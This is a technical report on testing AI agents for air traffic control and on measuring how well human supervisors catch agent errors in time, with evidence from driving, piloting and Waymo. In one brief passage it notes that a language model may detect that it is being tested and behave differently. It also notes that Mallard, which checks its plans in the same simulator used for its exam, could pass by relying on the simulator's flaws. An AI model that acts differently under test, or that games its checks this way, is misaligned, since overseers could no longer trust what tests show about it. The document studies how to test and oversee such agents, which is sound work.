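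Counting losses of separation gives the risky climb and the careful one the same score whenever the risky one happens to work. The count also provides little evidence after such a short test. By the rule of three, 1.5 hours without a loss of separation shows only that the rate is probably below about two an hour. Supporting a rate below one per 1,000 hours would take 3,000 hours without a loss, or 6,000 exam runs.

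The instructors' comments are more informative because the lapses they describe are much more common than actual losses. If Hawk's seven lapses occurred in one 1.5-hour exam, the rate was nearly five an hour, with a 95% range of roughly two to ten if the lapses were independent. Half a day of testing is enough to show that this rate is too high, but far too short to show that an agent without such lapses is safe.

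Simulation could supply more hours. The twin runs a single sector at about 50 times real speed, so 3,000 hours of traffic would take 60 hours if the agent could keep pace. Instructors cannot watch at that speed, so grading would have to be automatic. The twin already computes indicators of whether safety is assured, but Pepper and colleagues accept that its measures do not fully capture whether an agent's intentions are appropriate. An obvious next step would be to check the automatic indicators against instructors' verdicts on the same runs before relying on them for thousands of hours.

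Carvell and colleagues point out that a single perceived error is often enough to reduce the Safety grade severely, so the failure does not mean that Hawk controlled badly throughout. However, trainees who pass this exam are not yet controllers. They go on to advanced training, and an agent that passed would have reached the same point.

Controllers have also found fault with the agents outside the exam. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers thought aloud while watching Hawk and Falcon handle simulated traffic. The display marked the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant to its next move and, for Falcon, also showed the full plan. The controllers often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling. In one case, Hawk treated two aircraft as a potential conflict because the one behind was 12 knots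 faster, a difference the controllers dismissed as "basically nothing". The faster aircraft would need 25 minutes to gain 5 nautical miles. The controllers also could not understand why Hawk kept steering an aircraft that could have returned to its own navigation.

Hawk appears too cautious in some situations and not cautious enough in others, which suggests that its rules do not yet reflect how a controller weighs risks. The study is preliminary and reports quotations instead of counts, so it cannot show how common either fault is. It also found that controllers did not always trust an agent whose reasoning they could see. One controller described growing steadily more negative as an agent repeated the same mistake.

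### An agent that tests its plans first

A newer Bluebird agent, Mallard, is designed to address this weakness. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* describes how Mallard simulates up to an hour of traffic before it commits to a plan. It repeats the simulation with different winds, with slower pilot responses, and with a 15-minute loss of radio contact in which every aircraft continues with its last instruction. It accepts the plan only if the aircraft stay separated in every simulation. The risky climb in the example above should fail this check.

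Mallard keeps the calculation manageable by working in airspace where aircraft follow fixed routes guided by satellite navigation, so it only has to choose lanes, heights and speeds instead of considering every possible heading. When it finds a conflict, it goes through a ranked list of standard solutions, beginning with a sideways move for head-on traffic and then a descent or a climb. It simulates the whole sector again after each change, since solving one conflict can create another. If three successive changes do not produce a safe plan, it goes back and tries a different combination. If it runs out of combinations, it sends the two aircraft to unoccupied heights and alerts a human controller.

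British controllers who walked through example scenarios found Mallard's logic familiar and its manoeuvres sound. Early tests on a small subset of the training exercises also went well, but Mallard has not yet taken the full exam.

When it does, its examiners will face a new problem, because Mallard checks its plans in BluebirdDT and the exam runs there too. If BluebirdDT simulates some aircraft climbing faster than they really do, Mallard will approve a plan that depends on the faster climb, and the exam will show the plan working. Examiners could avoid this by running the exam on a different simulator, or by making the simulated aircraft behave differently from the model that Mallard uses. They should also test the last resort separately, because the controller then receives a problem that the agent has just failed to solve, possibly with little time left.

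### From recorded traffic to live traffic

Bluebird's next step is a shadow trial, a test on live data in which nobody carries out the AI's decisions. Karp and Iannotta described the plan in the magazine *Aerospace America*. Flight data would leave the control centre at Swanwick through a one-way link, an agent would direct digital copies of the aircraft, and the researchers would compare its performance with that of the controllers on duty. In a rehearsal with recorded traffic, an agent handled a sector between 20,000 and 30,000 feet above London while human controllers handled the one above it. The Turing Institute called the results promising but gave no figures.

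The live trial was due in 2026. In January, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) still listed it as an aim and described the link to live data as under development. However, Pepper and colleagues wrote in the same month that the twin had a live feed. The project does not appear to have published any trial results by early December.

A shadow trial would test the agent on the variety of real traffic, which the exams lack, and for many more hours. If an agent shadowed one sector around the clock for a year without a loss of separation, the rule of three would support a rate below about one per 2,900 hours. But the evidence would still be partly simulated. Once an agent turns an aircraft that the real controller left alone, the real flight no longer shows what would have happened, and the twin has to simulate the rest. Traffic outside the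 agent's sector replays the live data, so neighbouring controllers would not react to anything the agent did.

### Language models on the radio

The Bluebird agents send their instructions as computer commands and never have to speak to a pilot. In an August 2026 study, Ghazanfari and colleagues tested how nine language models answered a pilot's radio calls, but gave them no radar picture and no aircraft to keep apart.

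The transcript of the San Francisco Bay flight has 36 exchanges. The researchers varied the model's instructions, from a one-line role to a long list of rules. They also varied whether the model saw a transcript of another flight as an example, and whether the conversation so far contained its own earlier replies or the real controller's. They ran each combination three times, which produced 540 conversations and 19,440 replies.

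The researchers compared the replies with the real controller's words using several measures, including ROUGE-L, which scores from 0 to 1 how much wording two texts share in the same order. The best average was 0.31, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it was given the example and the real controller's earlier replies. An agent in service would not have a real controller's replies to draw on, and when the same model had to rely on its own earlier replies, it scored 0.275.

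Errors built up through the conversation, but mainly under the longest list of rules. With those instructions, the average score was 0.159 when models saw their own earlier replies and 0.224 when they saw the real controller's, and all nine models scored higher with the real replies. A bare acknowledgement earlier in the conversation seems to have made another one more likely. Under the lightest instructions, it made almost no difference which replies the models saw. The real replies also introduced errors, because models that had seen a controller report winds and pressure settings began to report invented ones.

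The score of 0.31 is hard to interpret because a controller can often give several different correct replies, and ROUGE-L measures only similarity to the one in the transcript. The study has no score for a second human controller on the same flight, so we can't tell how far 0.31 falls short of what a competent controller would score. It covers one flight in one area, and the pilot's lines are fixed, so the pilot never queries a strange instruction as a real pilot would. The study also predates today's leading models.

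The marks for content are more useful. The researchers had another model, GPT-5.5, grade the 4,500 replies that came closest to the transcript. It gave an average of about 4.1 out of 5 for handling callsigns but only 2.1 for operational correctness. A human expert who marked 180 of the replies gave scores about a point higher, but also rated correctness lowest. This was the only human marker, and they could see GPT-5.5's marks while working, whereas Bluebird checked its marking with at least seven instructors per run. The ranking of strengths and weaknesses is therefore more trustworthy than the absolute scores. Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that current language models should stay outside the control loop. For the models they tested, the marks for correctness support this conclusion better than the similarity scores do.

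### Language models separating drones

*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (Sharifi, Zongo and Wei, 2026) did put language models in charge of moving aircraft, in a simulation of delivery drones over Frisco, Texas. At each step, a model received a description of a drone's surroundings and chose whether the drone should accelerate, hold its speed or slow down. The researchers started with a small, 7-billion-parameter model built for mathematics and trained it further on simulator examples in which hand-written safety rules supplied the right answers.

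On new examples, the original model chose the right action 27% of the time. Training it to imitate the rules raised this to 88%. A second method, which rewarded the better of several attempted answers, reached 53%.

The researchers then tested the models in simulated flight. They ran ten episodes in each of three traffic layouts, with ten drones following the language model and the rest following the rules. The original model averaged 3.4 to 4.0 near mid-air collisions per episode. The best-trained model averaged 1.0 to 1.9, but only 52% to 77% of its drones completed their flights without a near mid-air collision.

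A model that is right 88% of the time can perform this badly because each flight involves many decisions. If a drone makes 20 decisions and each has an independent 12% chance of being wrong, only about 8% of flights will contain no wrong decisions. Most wrong decisions do no harm, but in dense traffic some will. "Right" here also means agreeing with the hand-written rules, and the study does not report how often drones would nearly collide if all of them followed those rules. Some of the near-collisions may therefore come from the rules themselves. Speed also limits the original model, which took about 0.2 seconds per drone. The delay grew in proportion to the number of drones, so ten drones would take about two seconds.

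The gap between this small model's two scores matters for tests of any agent, because an agent can score high on single decisions and still often create danger when it makes them in sequence. The scores themselves don't show what the best current models could do.

### What these tests leave out

Bluebird's published scope list excludes 22 behaviours that the exam for human trainees can cover. Nine of them concern communication, including using standard phrases, adjusting speech to the situation and checking that a pilot has read an instruction back correctly. The twin also lets an agent send several instructions at once, whereas a real radio frequency carries one voice at a time. If an instruction and its read-back take ten seconds, a controller can give at most six a minute, and a plan that needs eight a minute will fall behind. The San Francisco study covers some of the language but has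 no traffic, so neither test shows whether an agent can talk to pilots while keeping their aircraft apart.

Emergencies are also largely missing. Pepper and colleagues report that radio failures, aircraft straying into controlled airspace and losses of cabin pressure still have to be set up by hand in the twin, though they plan to automate this. The exam does not cover aircraft without a working transponder. Such events are rare, so even a long shadow trial might include few of them, and testers will have to create them on purpose. Testing language models is harder still, because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in service.

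The exams also leave out most teamwork. A controller often works with a planning colleague and negotiates with neighbouring sectors, but in the exam the agreements between sectors are fixed in advance. NATS wants its agents to help controllers and potentially to advise them, while Keane and colleagues place the agents between EASA's Levels 2 and 3, able to choose and carry out actions that a person can override. The twin lets a controller take over individual aircraft from an agent, but in the exams instructors graded the agents working alone. The results therefore do not show how often or how quickly a controller would have noticed Hawk's seven lapses.

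## Testing whether a supervisor catches the agent's errors in time

A supervisor catches an error in time only if her correction takes effect before the error causes harm. She has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and send an instruction, and then the vehicle has to respond.

### The time budget

Suppose an agent has put two airliners 30 nautical miles apart on a head-on course at the same height, closing at 900 knots as in the earlier example. They will breach the 5-mile minimum separation after 100 seconds, when they have covered 25 miles between them.

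The controller cannot spend all of that time thinking, because the remedy also takes time. If she sends one aircraft down 1,000 feet at 1,500 feet a minute, the descent takes 40 seconds. Suppose the instruction and read-back take 10 seconds, and the crew need another 10 to start the descent. Fifteen seconds is a reasonable allowance for her decision. In *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (2026), Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues report that controllers who reviewed a prototype assistant wanted 10 or 15 seconds to veto its next action.

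A turn takes up more of the available time. If one aircraft turned instantly through an angle θ when the two were d miles apart, they would pass each other at a distance of d × sin(θ/2). For a 30-degree turn to keep them 5 miles apart, d must be at least 19.3 miles, and the aircraft are that close 43 seconds after the error. A real airliner at this speed needs nearly half a minute to turn through 30 degrees, which reduces the available time by about 13 seconds. The turn therefore has to begin within about 30 seconds of the error.

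| Seconds | Descent of 1,000 feet | Turn of 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| From the error to the loss of separation | 100 | 100 |
| Aircraft's manoeuvre | −40 | −70 |
| Crew's reaction | −10 | −10 |
| Instruction and read-back | −10 | −10 |
| Controller's decision | −15 | −15 |
| Left for noticing and understanding | 25 | −5 |

A controller has 25 seconds to notice and understand the error if she chooses the descent, but if she chooses to turn a single aircraft, she is too late even if she notices at once. A test should therefore record which remedy the supervisor chose as well as how fast she reacted.

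Only the manoeuvre times follow from the speeds and geometry. The crew and radio times are assumptions, and the 15 seconds is what two controllers said they preferred for routine tasks. If the crew took 20 seconds to react, the 25 seconds would shrink to 15. If the display refreshed every 5 seconds and the controller needed two refreshes to see a change of course, she would lose another 10 seconds.

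Testers should replace such assumptions with measurements from the control room in question. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, notes that air traffic control systems log every action controllers make, including what they say on the radio. Testers can use those logs to time everything from the controller's instruction onwards, but they would need eye tracking or interviews to establish when the controller noticed the problem.

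The average response time is not enough to judge whether controllers catch the error in time. If the times they took to notice and understand it were normally distributed, with a mean of 20 seconds and a standard deviation of 10 seconds, 31% of controllers would need more than the 25 seconds available.

Aviation has no settled method for checking such figures. The Boeing 737 MAX accidents called into question the company's assumptions about how fast pilots would respond, and regulators then asked two standards committees to look at the problem. In a May 2025 NASA paper, *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues report that manufacturers test crew reactions by their own internal processes and that the industry still has no established best-practice document.

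### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have timed drivers far more thoroughly than controllers. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined results from 129 experiments on 4,556 people, nearly all in driving simulators. The experiments measured how long drivers took to brake, steer or press a button after an alert or a dangerous event on the road. The average across 520 conditions was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 70 miles an hour travels about 85 metres.

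Average response times for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and much of that spread has identifiable causes. Drivers holding a phone or another device took 1.33 seconds longer to respond than drivers with free hands. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to alerts they could hear or feel than to purely visual ones, although few experiments made that comparison. They also responded more slowly when they had more time. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so a long response time can reflect a lack of urgency rather than an inability to respond faster.

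These figures probably underestimate how long a supervisor would take to find an error unaided. An alert prompted the driver in 486 of the 520 conditions, so most of the experiments measured how people respond to a warning. An agent that makes a mistake without recognising it gives no warning. Response times also leave out people who never respond, so a test has to count them too.

In their summer school slides, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) cautioned that their own meta-analysis covered how fast drivers took over but not how well they then drove, and that it used averages, which hide slow individuals. They wrote that "collisions are outliers", meaning that crashes come from the slow end of the range. In the 2019 data, the average takeover time and the spread around it rose together, with a correlation of 0.82, which suggests that slower conditions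 are also less predictable.

### Why supervisors miss errors

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, including the hardest situations. Automation also takes away the everyday practice that would prepare the operator for those situations. Bainbridge cited research on vigilance (watching for rare events) which found that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can no longer pay effective attention to a display on which little happens.

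Supervisors can also miss errors when they are busy. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reported that complacency, in which people check an automated task less than they should, arises mainly when other work competes for their attention. They distinguished this from automation bias, in which people use the machine's output as a substitute for their own judgement and may follow wrong advice or fail to act because no alert has sounded. Experts showed both effects, and simple practice did not remove complacency. A busy sector can therefore make a controller complacent, in addition to the strain that a quiet sector puts on vigilance.

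Controllers also depend on a mental picture of where each aircraft is going, what they have promised its crew and what they plan to do next. A controller who gives every instruction updates this picture as she works. If an agent gives the instructions, she has to work out its plan from what the aircraft do, and the 25 seconds may have passed by the time she has done so.

A supervisor's skills fade gradually without practice. The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) warns in its *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group* (2026) that restricting controllers to rare interventions erodes the skills they need for unexpected events. It wants controllers to stay involved in core decisions and to have clear procedures and training for when the tools fail. IFATCA represents controllers, whose jobs are at stake, and the report offers no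 measurements, but its argument closely follows Bainbridge's.

People are not always poor monitors, and their performance depends partly on how the job is designed. Neogi and colleagues trace the popular claim that people monitor poorly to a famous report on dividing work between people and machines, which said only that people are poor passive monitors. The safety driver in the fatal 2018 Uber crash was looking away from the road, but the broader evidence from driving is less uniform. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, describe earlier findings as mixed: some experiments found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

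### Whether more automation makes failures harder to catch

If an agent takes over more of the job, its supervisor may do worse when the agent fails. Human factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, using a 2014 meta-analysis that three of them helped write. The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

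The experiments used different tasks and measures, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by level of automation and by performance, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A score of 1 means that performance always rose with automation, and −1 means that it always fell. While the automation worked, the average score was 0.51, a clear benefit. When it broke down and people had to do the task by hand, the average across nine experiments was −0.34.

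The harm seemed greatest when automation moved from analysing information, as a conflict detector does, to choosing actions, as an agent does. For experiments that crossed from one to the other, the average after a breakdown was −0.90, but this figure appears to rest on only two experiments. Most of the 18 experiments used students, and the one with air traffic controllers found no effect in either direction.

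Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack model with expert operators, who ran realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room with different degrees of computer support. More automation did not make the operators worse at handling failures, and the researchers concluded that the model has little to offer designers of complex systems.

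Wickens and colleagues objected that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant failed while the computer support kept working, and good support could well help an operator deal with a broken valve. They also pointed out that each condition had only eight crews, and that the operators' own ratings suggested they felt less in touch with the process as automation increased. The objection about the valve is persuasive, since a supervisor of an agent has to cope with the agent's own errors. But showing that a contrary experiment was a poor test does not establish the effect among professionals, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open.

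The experiments give good reason to suspect that a controller will miss more errors when the agent chooses the actions, but they do not measure the miss rate in any particular control room. A safety case therefore cannot resolve the question by citing either side of the debate.

### People given wrong advice

More recent experiments have counted how often people accept wrong advice from an AI, though mostly outside transport. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials, and the cadets less than half as often. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

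The 9% rate may count all trials, including those in which the advice was correct, in which case people followed more than 9% of the wrong advice. The experiment also did not test whether people failed to act when the AI gave no warning, only whether they followed bad advice. Failing to act without a warning is the main problem for a supervisor on the loop. The gap between the two groups does show that results from the general public may not carry over to trained staff.

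*Beyond AI advice* (2026) drew on ten datasets in which the AI was right 77% of the time. When wrong advice contradicted a choice people had already made, they rejected it in 80% of cases. But such contradictions were uncommon because people working independently tended to make the same mistakes as the AI.

A controller who has already planned how to separate two aircraft may be good at spotting an agent's bad plan, while one who is only watching may have no plan to compare it with. This is a reason to prefer designs that keep controllers planning, perhaps by having them commit to a solution for some conflicts before they see the agent's.

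### What controllers want from an automated assistant

European researchers in the MAHALO project have tested AI advice on working controllers, but their aim was to learn whether controllers prefer advice that resembles their own decisions and whether explanations help. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* describes two field studies in two EU countries, with 35 controllers in all. The researchers first recorded how each controller resolved conflicts and used the recordings to train a machine-learning system. In the main experiment, controllers received advice that matched their own style, the group's average style or a calculated optimum. The advice appeared as a simple line showing the proposed course, a more detailed diagram, or the diagram with a written explanation.

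*Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research service, reports that controllers were more open to advice that matched their preferred solutions and did not add to their workload. They were less willing to accept every proposal without inspecting it first. This caution is good in a supervisor, but inspection takes time, and an agent that doesn't wait may act before the inspection is finished.

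According to CORDIS, MAHALO's measures included acceptance, agreement and workload. None of these shows whether controllers catch bad advice. A controller who agrees with everything would score well on agreement but might miss every error. Personalising the advice could even make errors harder to catch. If a controller tends to underestimate how fast aircraft climb, a system trained on her decisions may learn to do the same, and its mistakes will look right to her. A trial of personalised advice should therefore include the kinds of errors the controller tends to make herself.

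Veyrié and colleagues describe the CODA project, which delegated tasks more cautiously. Its assistant handles only routine support tasks and leaves separation and conflict resolution to the controller. It either recommends an action and waits for approval or, in a more active mode, announces an action and carries it out unless the controller vetoes it.

Eight experienced controllers, all instructors, helped shape the design in three workshops between November 2023 and October 2024. They valued help with routine work but wanted to see what the assistant was doing and to be able to take back a task until the assistant had started it. At the final workshop, which only two controllers attended, they said the prototype's 5-second veto window was "much too short" and wanted about five minutes' notice of any change in how much the assistant would do. Nobody measured how well the controllers caught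 errors.

They observe that whether a task is routine depends on the situation. Managing a holding pattern, for instance, may be routine with two aircraft and critical with ten. A fixed list of tasks that an agent may perform could therefore be unsafe, because it could allow the agent to act when its supervisor has the least time to correct it.

### Flying with one pilot at the controls

Airline pilots already check each other's work, which is a well-tested form of human oversight. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, with better automation compensating for the second pilot's absence. EASA calls this an extended minimum-crew operation and commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to find out whether it could be as safe as having two pilots on duty.

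*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes one of the experiments. In September 2024, nine crews each flew two flights in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. The captain left the cockpit, and the co-pilot had to deal with either a passenger becoming seriously ill or the loss of two hydraulic systems. The procedure barred the returning captain from taking part in decisions for 15 minutes, to allow for grogginess after sleep.

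In eight of the 18 flights, the co-pilot diverted without waiting for the captain to be back on duty. Four of those eight crews later corrected the co-pilot's choice of airport. One co-pilot discovered that his chosen airport was closed only while explaining his decision to the captain. Another accidentally switched off the autopilot and noticed because a warning sounded. During the hydraulic failure, three co-pilots rated their mental workload so high that the researchers considered them close to their limit.

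The 15-minute rule also proved hard to follow. The captain began helping early in five of the nine medical flights and six of the nine hydraulic ones. A procedure that requires a supervisor to watch an emergency without helping may fail in practice, even if it seems sensible.

The crews in the experiment knew that something would interrupt the rest period, the captains never slept, and nine crews are too few for reliable statistics. The experiment also had no comparison group of crews with both pilots present throughout, so the results do not show how many of the same mistakes two pilots would have made. The results do give concrete examples of errors that a second person helped to correct.

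The project's overall conclusion was that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, identify three main gaps:

- **Noticing that the pilot is incapacitated.** A simulation study suggested that a colleague takes about 90 seconds on average. Existing sensors are less accurate, especially when the pilot is only partly impaired.
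- **Checking the pilot's work.** The researchers found no technology or procedure that replaces a second pilot's cross-checks in all relevant situations.
- **Waking the other pilot.** Earlier research suggests that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes, and people judge their own recovery poorly.

This conclusion does not prove that the idea is unsafe. Manufacturers did not give the researchers details of several planned support systems, so nobody outside the companies could estimate how well those systems would work. An applicant who wants to replace a human check has to supply evidence of how well the replacement works.

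The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' union body, welcomed the finding and, according to the magazine FLYER, considered single-pilot operations stalled for now. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reported that EASA had paused work on new rules until cockpits have, among other things, better systems for managing workload and monitoring the pilot's health. Manufacturers had argued that today's cockpit automation already makes it feasible to fly for long periods with one pilot. AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) predicted that Airbus would continue its research.

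Rutten and colleagues found that crews had difficulty working together again after the break, partly because the resting pilot had been out of touch for so long. An agent's supervisor in a control room may face a similar problem. At EASA's Level 3A, for example, an alert would call a remote supervisor to a sector where the situation had developed without her. The time allowed for her to respond has to include learning what has happened, which could take much longer than 25 seconds.

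### Designing a seeded-error test

A seeded-error test should take place in a simulator, where a missed error harms nobody. Airports already use a similar test, in which software inserts false images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage to check whether screeners notice them.

**Testers should draw the errors from the agent's own record.** For Hawk, they could begin with the seven lapses its examiners noted. For a language model, they could include a reply that omits a required instruction but sounds normal because it says "Roger". *AIRHILT* (2025), a simulation platform for testing automated warnings, shows how to script subtler errors. In one scenario, the tower clears an aircraft to land on runway 01, the pilot reads back runway 19, and the tower replies "roger". Later the tower clears another aircraft to take off from runway 01. The platform compares the time of each warning with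 when the conflict begins, and testers could time a controller's intervention in the same way.

Each error needs its own deadline, calculated from a time budget like the one above. An intervention counts as a miss if it comes after the deadline or creates a new conflict. The test should include errors that trigger no alert and errors caused by false data on the controller's own display.

**Seeded errors should be rare.** If the agent gives one unsafe instruction per 1,000 hours, as in the running example, a controller might see about one a year. Even one seeded error per eight-hour shift is 125 times the agent's rate. Someone who has just caught an error expects another and watches more closely. Zhang and colleagues found such an effect in drivers, who took control a full second faster the second time than the first.

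A test that shows each controller many errors can understate the miss rate in service. Suppose, in an invented example, that controllers catch the first error 80% of the time and later ones 98% of the time, because the first puts them on their guard. If each controller sees ten errors, the test will give a miss rate of 3.8%. In service, where errors are a year apart, every error is more like the first, so the miss rate could be 20%, about five times as high.

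Testers can reduce this bias by showing more controllers fewer errors each and by reporting first errors separately. If 29 controllers each met one unexpected error and all of them caught it, the result would support a 90% catch rate for first errors. Supporting a 99% rate would take 299 controllers, which few employers could provide. As a compromise, testers can seed errors at several rates, such as one an hour, one a shift and one a week. If the catch rate falls as errors become rarer, the safety case should not use the best result.

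A test of supervisors should cover whole working shifts with normal breaks. Half-hour runs suit tests of an agent, but they end at about the point where a person's vigilance starts to fail. The shifts should include nights, handovers, and both quiet and busy traffic. The agent's errors should occur at unpredictable times, including the first minutes after a controller takes over a sector. Participants should know that the agent may make mistakes, but not when or how many.

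Testers should count false alarms, in which the controller overrides a safe instruction. Suppose the agent gives 60,000 safe instructions for every unsafe one, and the controller overrides one safe instruction in a thousand. She will then intervene needlessly 60 times for each real error. Some of these interventions will cause delay, and a few may create new conflicts. They may also teach her that the agent is usually right when she disagrees with it, which could make her slower to intervene when it is wrong.

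**The supervisors should be licensed controllers with experience of the sector.** Students may miss errors that professionals would catch, and a few enthusiastic instructors may do better than the average controller on a night shift, so participants should come from the ordinary roster. Controllers working alone also make mistakes, so some participants should also handle the same traffic without the agent, to test whether the agent and its supervisor together are safer than the present arrangement.

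A single trial cannot show how controllers' skills fade over months or years. If an agent enters service, its operator could repeat the test every six months with new errors and compare the results. If controllers catch a smaller share of the errors over time, that would be a reason to give them more manual work or to restrict what the agent does.

Even a well-designed test will miss part of what people contribute. Neogi and colleagues cite an analysis of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55% of the incidents, and in more than 45% of those cases the crew had no checklist or set procedure to follow. Testers can only seed errors they have thought of, so the catch rate does not measure a supervisor's ability to improvise.

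### The missing tests of language-model agents

Few tests of this kind have involved working controllers, whatever the type of agent. No published trial seems to have put a language model in charge of air traffic, inserted errors into its instructions and counted how many a licensed controller caught in time, though companies or regulators may have unpublished results. The San Francisco Bay and drone studies tested language models without a supervisor, and the experiments on wrong advice mostly involved people with no responsibility for traffic.

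A small first trial could test whether a language model's explanations help controllers catch errors or only slow them down. It could compare 29 controllers who see the explanations with 29 who do not, each facing one unexpected error. That would be too small to support a catch rate above 90% in either group, but large enough to reveal a serious weakness. If controllers missed 20% of such errors, a group of 29 would have less than a 1% chance of catching all 29 errors.

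## Reading the record of driverless vehicles supervised from a distance

Few trials have tested air traffic controllers as supervisors of an AI agent, but driverless taxis have carried passengers under remote supervision for years and have the largest public service record of any AI agent in transport. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Its record is strong evidence that the service as a whole has few injury crashes, but much weaker evidence that its remote supervisors catch errors.

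### Three supervisory jobs

People supervise automated cars in three different ways, and results for one job do not carry over to another.

| Job | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Sits in the car, watches the road throughout and takes the controls when the software goes wrong | The car carries on with its error |
| Remote assistance | Answers a question from a car that still does its own driving, such as whether it may cross a junction | The car usually waits where it is |
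| Remote driving | Steers, brakes and accelerates over a data link | The car needs an automatic way to stop safely |

A safety driver is on the loop, whereas a remote assistant is closer to being in the loop, though only for the questions the software sends. Errors the software does not detect never reach the assistant, so a safety case should not count remote assistance as a check on them.

### How Waymo's crash rate compares with that of human drivers

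Waymo publishes a comparison of its driverless vehicles' crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It updates the comparison as new crash data come in. The data on its own crashes come from reports that every driverless operator must file with the US road safety regulator.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
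|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The ranges come from a Poisson calculation on those counts. This calculation treats the human benchmark as exact, so it slightly understates the uncertainty.

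The figure for serious injuries depends on only three crashes. Waymo adds a crash to this category only after it obtains the police report, so two late reports would cut the reduction from 95% to 91%. The company does not compare deaths separately because it has too few miles to detect a difference. Its total mileage is just short of the 275 million fatality-free miles that the rule of three requires.

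The benchmark covers passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. For injury crashes, Waymo also raises the human crash rate to allow for the roughly 32% that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and the reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 74%. The airbag comparison shows an 82% reduction without any such correction, so the correction does not explain the result.

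Waymo's reported reduction in crashes varies between cities mostly because human crash rates vary. The company reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles, although its own rates are similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. The human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. It therefore helps to check a new city's benchmark before interpreting its percentage.

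The advantage also varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, against 404 expected. The improvement was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 against 169 expected. These now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, so it does not show how often another driver ran into the back of a Waymo.

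### What outside researchers question

Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and the cities where Waymo operates get little snow. Claims about driving on other roads, on freeways or in snow need separate evidence.

Waymo compares its cars with all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones and people in old cars without modern safety features. That fairly measures whether the service is safer than current traffic, but a passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober taxi driver needs a different comparison. Waymo says there is no public data on crash rates for taxi or ride-hailing drivers. It cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found 90% fewer injury claims than for people driving recent models. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on its insurance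 research, so the study is not fully independent.

The crash reports are public, but the mileage comes from Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids relying on mileage by comparing the mix of crash types for all driverless operators with the mix for human drivers. This method cannot show whether a company crashes more or less often than people do, though its results agree in direction with Waymo's on intersection and single-vehicle crashes. The paper also cites an earlier Waymo study, covering 7.1 million miles, in which injury crashes were 80% lower but police-reported crashes were only 55% lower, so a single percentage can hide a weaker result for minor crashes.

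Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, so its crash rate averages the current version with retired ones. None of these objections seems large enough to reverse the main finding. The 82% reduction in injury crashes would disappear only if the human benchmark were more than five times too high.

### Why a crash rate does not isolate the remote staff

A crash rate reflects the whole service, including the software, the maps, the maintenance crews, the remote staff and the managers who decide when to take cars off the road. Suppose, as an invented example, that Waymo's cars ask for help 1,000 times per million miles. The published rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would be consistent with any of three cases. If the staff stop two injury crashes in those 1,000 requests, the rate without them would be about 2.67. If they stop none, it would still be 0.67. If they stop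 none and occasionally cause a crash by giving a wrong answer, it would be lower than 0.67.

To tell these cases apart, an assessor would need a log showing, for each request, what the car planned to do, what answer it received and what it then did. Simulation could estimate what would have happened without the answer. The company could also run a seeded-error test by attaching dangerous proposals to some requests.

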